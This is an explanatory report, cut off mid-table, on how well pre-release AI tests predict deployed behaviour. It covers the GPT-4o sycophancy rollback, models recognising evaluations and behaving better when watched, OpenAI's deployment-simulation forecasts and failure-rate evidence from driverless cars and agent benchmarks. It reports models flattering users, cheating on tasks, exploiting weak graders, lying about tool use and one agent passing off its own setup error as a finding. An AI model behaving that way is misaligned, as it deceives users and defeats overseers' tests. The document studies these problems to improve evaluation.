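A shop that picks a refund agent by its test scores assumes that the agent will treat customers as it treated the test messages. Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts what a system does in use. To measure it, researchers have to record a forecast before release and compare it with what the system does afterwards. OpenAI has done this for some of its GPT-5 models. It has also published an account of an earlier release that behaved badly even though most checks had looked good.

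### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was much more sycophantic (too eager to please) than the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Unlike the Claude Code faults, this problem came from retraining. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

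Before the release, OpenAI ran several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of tasks to measure maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked with the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
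- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared ratings, preferences and usage.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

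More testing of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that 55% of 1,000 trial users preferred the new version, giving a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Testing 100,000 users would have reduced the error to 0.16 and measured their preferences very precisely, but OpenAI still would not have known whether the model praised bad plans. In the formula that treats a benchmark score as a weighted sum of a model's qualities plus noise, sycophancy had a weight of about zero in the offline evaluations. It may even have had a positive weight in the A/B tests, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

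The A/B tests and the training both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the tests. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some releases early.

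OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. Its evaluations of hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches, so a sycophancy score with the same status might not have stopped the update either.

### Why a good score can mislead

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI) gives three reasons why conventional tests predict behaviour poorly: they cover too few situations, their tasks differ from ordinary use, and models can often recognise them as tests.

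People can only write tests for failures they have thought of, so tests cover a narrow range of behaviour. This is why tests before release missed the problem with GPT-4o and the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour.

A test that covers every situation can still mislead if its mix of tasks differs from real use. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on messages of which half are attempts at fraud, compared with 1% of real requests. The current version mishandles 20% of the fraudulent messages and 2% of the ordinary ones. A new version mishandles 10% and 3%. Switching to the new version lowers the error rate on the test from 11% to 6.5%, but raises it with real customers from about 2.2% to 3.1%.

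Developers have good reason to fill tests with difficult cases, because a random sample might miss a rare but severe failure. However, the score from such a test is a poor estimate of how often customers will see a failure, and it can even mislead developers about whether failures are becoming more or less common.

Task length also matters. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and built new evaluations from the failures. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, and it advises that evaluations reflect the mix and length of real tasks.

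### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. The usual worry is that such a model will behave better than it would with real users, and so look safer than it is.

The latest models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

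The 96% figure covers cases in which the model considered whether it was being tested. For the 43% figure, an investigator examined the model's internal workings, and a judge looked for evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. Awareness of a test could make a choice safer or less safe.

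A fall in how often models say they are being tested can be just as hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the fall is not clearly an improvement. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, a model may recognise fewer tests or may recognise them without saying so.

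A model may also be able to recognise a test without thinking about it. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to sort records of the model's work into tests and real use. The copies labelled 99.9% of the records from AIME, a mathematics contest, as tests, but the model had reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it in only 1.5% of them. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming and gives the example of a model speculating that the scoring might check for certain keywords.

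To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This supports the common worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, although suppressing a feature may have disturbed other behaviour too.

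A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

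The same post shows how a good score might fail to predict behaviour outside the test. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a set of such tasks, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice has the impression that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

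OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares agents' success rates in safety tests with their success rates in similar situations in production. The tests were long tasks in which the agents met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so the scores made the products look less safe than they were, whereas the usual worry is that tests make products look safer.

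Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation had no significant effect, but saying what it measured substantially raised or lowered the success rate, depending on whether the stated objective was correct. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the experiment, puts the swing at 74 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

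For example, a test message might warn a refund agent that the customer's account is under review. If the agent thinks it is being tested on whether it can complete a refund, it might ignore the warning and pay, but stop when a real customer's account carries the same warning. In OpenAI's study, the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, which fits this explanation.

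The objective may also help explain why OpenAI's result differs from peralice's. The line that peralice added mentioned a benchmark and described it as a measure of behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the graders wanted. The models and tasks also differed, so the hint may not be the whole explanation.

An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every score makes the model look better than it is. For the OpenAI agents, that correction would have moved the scores in the wrong direction. Hsu and Arnesen's estimate of the gap depends on how well they matched test situations with production ones. OpenAI has started to track the gap directly.

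### Forecasting from real conversations

Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested, avoids most of the cues that reveal a test by using real conversations. It works in five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each one up to a message from the user and removes everything after that.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
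3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer wasn't already tracking.
4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. Graders label the replies, and the share they label as misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The replayed conversations were hard for GPT-5.2 to recognise as tests. Copies of the model labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many conventional tests easy to recognise. The real conversations that the copies wrongly labelled as tests mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help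 with schoolwork.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows or treats as sensitive, such as hate and emotional reliance. The other nine include fabricating facts and lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes and applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases.

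### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from messages that had previously led models to misbehave. The other used the previous model's rates as its predictions.

The simulation did well at predicting the direction of large changes. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

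The gap comes partly from one category, extremism, where Challenging Prompts found no failures in any model and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong forecast. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right on 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Being unable to register a change is a real weakness in a test, but the 92% and 54% come from 13 cases. Only four of those belong to the GPT-5.4 forecast, where the simulation was right all four times and Challenging Prompts twice.

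In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates also followed the real ones closely. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easier to achieve than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 using the simulation and 0.87 using the previous model's rates.

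Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the forecast of no change, and it didn't. They scored each forecast *p* against the real share of misbehaving replies, θ, with the formula

loss = −[θ log *p* + (1 − θ) log(1 − *p*)]

A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The table shows incidents per 100,000 replies for five of the categories.

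| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the previous rate could not have done. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. These two results almost cancel out in the overall score, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

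Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted that it would become rarer, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. A company that relied on the forecast would have stopped worrying about a growing problem.

Many of the categories changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer can't know beforehand which categories will change, so it can't tell when to prefer the simulation.

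The timing of the forecasts also affects how strong they are as evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected errors in the comparison figures, which made both simpler forecasts harder to beat.

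The original forecasts beat Challenging Prompts in 7 of 9 categories, which chance could plausibly explain (*p* = 0.13). The April forecasts beat it in 8 (*p* = 0.006), which fell to 6 in the corrected analysis (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat the corrected result as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes. The evidence from forecasts made before a release is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

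### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations. If *r*(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages sent to GPT-5.2, and *r*(5.4) is its real rate, then

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

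The first ratio in brackets shows the effect of different messages, and the second shows the effect of an unrealistic simulation. These effects can partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate even though it contains both errors.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem the team has since fixed.

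Messages change over time as well. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the product's instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Tools are harder to simulate because an agent may edit files or send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team instead used another model to generate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

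With this help, a model trying to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without it, the figure was 11.6%. The test used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own records, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that it can predict how a new model will behave.

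### What the forecasts leave out

The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore don't cover uses such as a shop's refund agent built through the API.

The graders are also models. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies both before and after release, so comparing the two sets of labels can't reveal a mistake it makes in both. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate, but the true rate will be twice as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, though OpenAI had checked them in earlier work. For misbehaviour such as deception, the graders also read the tested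 model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intentions.

Even with realistic conversations, evaluators need to know what to look for. Replaying ordinary chats in April 2025 would probably have produced plenty of flattery, but OpenAI would have needed a grader or an audit that treated flattery as a fault. There is some evidence that the automated audit works, because it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. However, this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, and the team ran the audit after the fact. Very rare failures may not appear in the sample.

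OpenAI notes that evaluators outside the company generally can't use real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had three newer models each respond to 100,000 of these conversations.

Predictions based on WildChat, a public dataset, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning. On categories such as deception, the average error was a factor of 3.1 when graders couldn't read it and 2.5 when they could, though this difference may be due to chance. Public data can give a rough idea of which failures are common in ChatGPT, but WildChat may work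 less well for other companies' products because it came from ChatGPT users.

### Can a test of the model support claims about the product?

GPT-5.4's calculator hacking rate differed greatly between the simulation and the live product, even though the weights were the same and the messages could come from the same conversations. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a general argument about differences of this kind. They write a product's behaviour as

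*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the software around it, including instructions and tools, and *C* is the setting, including the users and any human oversight. Someone who tests only *M* can't work out *B*, because the same model could belong to many different products.

One example is a clinic that asks a model about a drug interaction. One product passes the question straight to the model and returns the answer. Another first makes the model ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines. Both products use the same weights, so a test of the model alone can't show which one a doctor is using.

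The argument is sound, but it proves only that a model's score can't establish how a product will behave. The score can still be useful evidence, since a model with no information about drug interactions will probably do badly in both products. A company can avoid most of the problem by testing its finished product on its own users' requests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks to find out what existing tests measure. Two trained coders from outside the research team read each benchmark's documentation and scored it from 0 to 2 on eight properties of an interaction. None of the 16 tests whether a model helps users check its answers. Only τ-bench received any points for testing whether users can control how the model reaches an answer, and it received 1. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

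Despite the close agreement, the result describes only the 16 benchmarks in the sample, which weren't chosen to be representative. Vishwarupe and colleagues first chose ten for their relevance to the argument and one that tests AI judges, then added five well-known ones to answer the objection that the sample was too small. The sample omits AA-Omniscience, for example, whose penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. The coders also applied the scale strictly, so a benchmark that partly covered a property could still get a 0, and another team could reasonably have scored some benchmarks higher.

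An experiment supports the argument more directly. The team tested three models in four setups, from a plain chatbot to one with instructions to help users verify answers, and collected 180 transcripts. The verification instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check its answers from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every setup. A company therefore can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

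GPT-4o is about two years older than Claude Opus 4.7, so the contrast may reflect the age gap more than differences between current models. Each combination had only about 15 transcripts, and no real users took part.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also answer the objection that companies already measure their products in use. Clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether a product meets the company's goals, which may differ from the users'. GPT-4o's trial is an example, because users liked a version that OpenAI later judged to be bad for them.

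### Evidence from 28 deployments

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) examine how systems with good scores performed in practice. They describe 28 cases (nine each from education and healthcare, six from software, and four from law and civil rights) and find three recurring problems.

One reason tests can fail to predict behaviour after release is that they measure a convenient substitute for what matters. Developers often judge AI-written code by whether it passes functional tests, yet about 40% of the completions in a study of GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security weakness. In healthcare, an algorithm used patients' past costs to measure their need for care. Among patients it rated equally at risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically enrolled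 for extra help, instead of 17.7%.

Tests also stop too soon to measure later effects on users. Students may complete more assignments with an AI system but remember less afterwards. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore want evaluators to measure how a person's abilities change, including what the person can do later without help. A system whose answers get a perfect score could still have a negative result on this measure.

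An average can also hide failures in particular places or groups. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose developers trained it on a small number of invented cases and one institution's treatment preferences. According to internal documents, clinicians called some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect".

The way the cases were chosen limits what they can show about tests in general. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe no search procedure or rule for including a case, and every case is an example of the gap they set out to document. They call the gap systematic, but a list of failures can't show how common failure is. If 1,000 products had passed their tests and only these 28 had failed in use, a pass would have correctly predicted success in use 97% of the time. If only 40 had passed, the figure would be 30%.

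Some of the cases are not deployments of generative AI. In one, Mondal and Bhardwaj infer from 2006 and 2011 research on how people memorise things that AI summaries plausibly harm learning. Another concerns false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

Hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model had done well in its maker's internal validation, but when outside researchers checked it on hospital patients, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. In this case, one good result failed to predict performance elsewhere, though the model was a conventional predictor and not a generative one.

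A fair estimate of predictive validity would need a list of products drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose the parts of such a list. Organisations would register what they planned to measure before introducing a system, then report the outcomes, including those of systems that worked, to a shared repository.

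## How often do AI products in use fail?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and outsiders seldom know both numbers for an AI product. A shop knows how many refunds its agent has paid, but it may hear about a wrong one only if the customer complains, and a customer who received too much has little reason to. A journalist who writes about the mistake doesn't know how many refunds went right. The available evidence comes from four sources, listed here from the most direct to the least:

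- Outcomes in service: somebody records both the failures and the amount of use. This gives a real failure rate for one product, place and period.
- Audits of live products: outsiders put questions to the version that customers use and grade the answers. This gives a rate for the auditors' questions, which may be harder than the customers' own.
- Realistic task tests: researchers build tasks that resemble people's work and run agents on them. This allows comparisons between agents but can't show how many failures would reach anybody, because nobody relies on the output.
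- Incident reports: people describe failures that did harm. These show that a failure can happen, but give no rate.

### Crashes per mile

Data on driverless car failures is unusually good because operators log every mile and US rules require them to report crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, covers the miles its cars drove without a human driver up to October 2023. It reports 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers. Their 2025 follow-up, which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, reports 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

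These percentages depend on which human drivers the researchers compare with the cars. Waymo has to report even light contact, while people often don't tell the police about a scraped bumper, so a raw count of crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. The researchers compare outcomes that are recorded for both Waymo and human drivers, such as injuries, and adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. They also compare the cars with human drivers in the same areas and leave out motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

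The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That average is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but less so for a passenger who could get a lift from a careful, sober friend. Part of Waymo's advantage might also come from the better safety equipment in newer cars. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, checked this in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

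Waymo staff contributed to all three papers, and serious crashes are so rare that the estimates for them are uncertain. The rates also cover only driving in places Waymo has chosen. Waymo can lower its failure rate by deciding which journeys to accept, as the shop can by keeping its agent away from gift cards.

Chatbots have no standard unit of use for measuring failure rates, as cars have miles driven. OpenAI's labelling of live conversations comes closest, because it counts all the replies, not just the failures. OpenAI found fabricated facts in about 0.3% of ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.4, but the total includes replies that translate a letter or tidy up a paragraph, where there is little to fabricate.

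### Audits of live products

Audits that ask only factual questions find much higher failure rates. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in mid-2025. Journalists then graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

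The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault. 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

The 45% is about 140 times OpenAI's 0.3%, but the two figures measure different things. A true answer could still fail the broadcasters' audit because it cited the wrong article. The audit also covered only news, which changes faster than a model's training data. Its prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Even the 20% for accuracy applies only to questions like the broadcasters', so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails at other tasks.

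Products for specialists can fail often too. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put just over 200 legal questions to research tools that their makers had advertised as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support its claim. In the 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

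Of the two tools with the lower rate, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The auditors put a false premise in some questions, such as a ruling that a court never made, to test whether the tool would point it out. Lawyers ask such questions by mistake, but probably less often than the auditors did, so a firm's own rate could be lower. All three products have changed since 2024.

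### Everyday errands

Tests of agents usually ask for a finished piece of work instead of an answer. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers the errands that people give to personal assistants. The researchers grouped more than 10 million requests from users who had agreed to share them, and developers built 100 tasks around the common patterns. A typical task comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. Some files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails.

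Between 7 November and 2 December 2026, the team ran 19 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort and three times each, making 84,600 attempts in total. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement. On average, 42.9% of attempts passed. GPT-6 Astra did best with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

Pass rates are much lower when an agent must meet every requirement to pass a task. Ninety of the tasks have a written list of requirements, averaging eight each. If an agent met each of eight independent requirements 94% of the time, it would pass only 61% of its attempts.

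One task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows a bistro as open, but an email confirms that it is booked for a private event that evening. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. Of the rest, 518 failed only because the agent didn't name the files behind its recommendation, which the user had asked for. Nearly all the answers would have satisfied someone who just wanted dinner, but without the file names, anyone checking the choice would have had to search the files again.

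More than half of the listed requirements concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email. Agents failed at least one safety requirement in 17.1% of all attempts. Of the attempts that met every other requirement, 11.2% still failed on safety. A busy user could easily accept such work because the task looks finished. Safety failures include omissions as well as harmful acts. In 646 of 846 attempts at one task, for instance, the agent's plan did not account for a school pickup. Koc and colleagues point out that this figure is not a count of children left without care.

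GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times. It passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks, at least one on 75.1%, and none on 24.9%. If it had a 62.5% chance of passing each attempt on every task, it would have passed all three about 24% of the time and failed all three about 5% of the time. Its failures evidently cluster on particular tasks, so a user could learn which errands not to delegate. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes these results as a fall in accuracy from 75% to 49% when the testers repeated the test, but the agent didn't get worse, because the two figures count the same attempts in different ways.

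The grading adds some error. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the 90 tasks that had written requirements, although it was also one of the models being tested. When people regraded a sample of its decisions on single requirements, they overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. One wrong fail is enough to make a good attempt fail, and wrong passes can make a bad attempt pass. Nobody regraded whole attempts, so the net effect on the pass rates is unknown.

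Even with perfect grading, GPT-6 Astra's 37.5% failure rate would not measure how often people's requests go wrong. Each task counts equally, no matter how common that kind of request is, and the review process screened tasks for difficulty as well as fairness.

### Professional work

Agents complete a smaller share of the work that people do for a living. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected projects that professionals had already finished. More than 250 experts in 55 fields helped to collect them. One acceptable project was to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Such projects take an expert hours to weeks.

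The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, earned full credit on 24.0% of the tasks, compared with 22.0% for Claude Code running Fable 5. The researchers also recorded partial credit. On the easiest of three groups of tasks, Codex fully passed 38.1% but averaged 64.7 out of 100. On the hardest, it passed none and averaged 11.2. The score doesn't show whether a client could use the unfinished work, since a 3D part that is 90% right may take minutes to fix or may not fit the machine.

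The results cover a public set of about 150 of the 1,490 tasks in the full collection. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), a news report from July, gives the best agent's pass rate as 26.2% on all tasks and 8.6% on the hardest ones. The current version of the paper gives 24.0% and 0%.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would open specialist software. A shop's agent might fail in a similar way if it knew how to send money but didn't understand the rules on returns.

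The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's work. Human judges compare the work with what a paid freelancer delivered for the same project, and it passes only if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, in July 2026, Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5%.

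Figures like these go out of date quickly. In June 2026, when the best rate was 4.17%, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who contributed to the index, as saying that she didn't expect a rapid jump. The best rate nearly quadrupled within weeks. Newer models account for only part of the increase, because the testers had also given the agents better software, more time and money, and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

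The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI agents on work that its own staff do. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain that the October 2026 test gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the information that a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) treat this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

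A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

Epoch's zero makes agents look less capable than users would find them, for two reasons. The test had only 11 tasks, so an agent that could do a fifth of such work would still have about a 9% chance of failing them all. Epoch had also removed a task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops the tasks agents can do, its success rate will stay low even when agents can do many of them.

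Some of the remaining mistakes were serious, however. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its report would have misled a reader who didn't check the setup.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

Incident databases collect accounts of harm from the news and from people who submit reports. Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index* counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. It is tempting to conclude that AI products became less safe, but the number of reports depends on three things:

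reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that somebody reports

If use doubled over that year and people reported the same share of failures, a 56% rise in reports would mean that the failure rate fell by 22%. If use stayed the same, the failure rate rose by 56%. If journalists became more interested in AI, the failure rate may not have changed. We can't tell from the count which of these happened. Use has certainly grown since. ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to figures that Koc and colleagues cite. But the number of weekly users is a poor measure of use, since one person may ask a single question and another may leave an agent working all day.

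People probably report only a tiny and uneven share of failures. A deleted production database makes the news, as happened with Replit, but a refund that is £5 too high does not. Nobody can estimate the total number of failures by assuming that, say, one in a thousand gets reported, because that share differs between products and changes with press attention and the law.

Incident reports are more useful when readers also know how many times the product was used. Health authorities could judge the reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination because they knew roughly how many doses each age group had received. An AI company could similarly publish how many tasks its agent attempted alongside the incidents the company confirmed. Without that count, testers can still use a report to decide what to look for.

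### Why the rates differ so much

The table expresses the main findings as failure rates.

| Product | Date | Sample | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo driverless cars | To October 2023 | 7.1 million miles | Crash with a reported injury | 0.6 per million miles |
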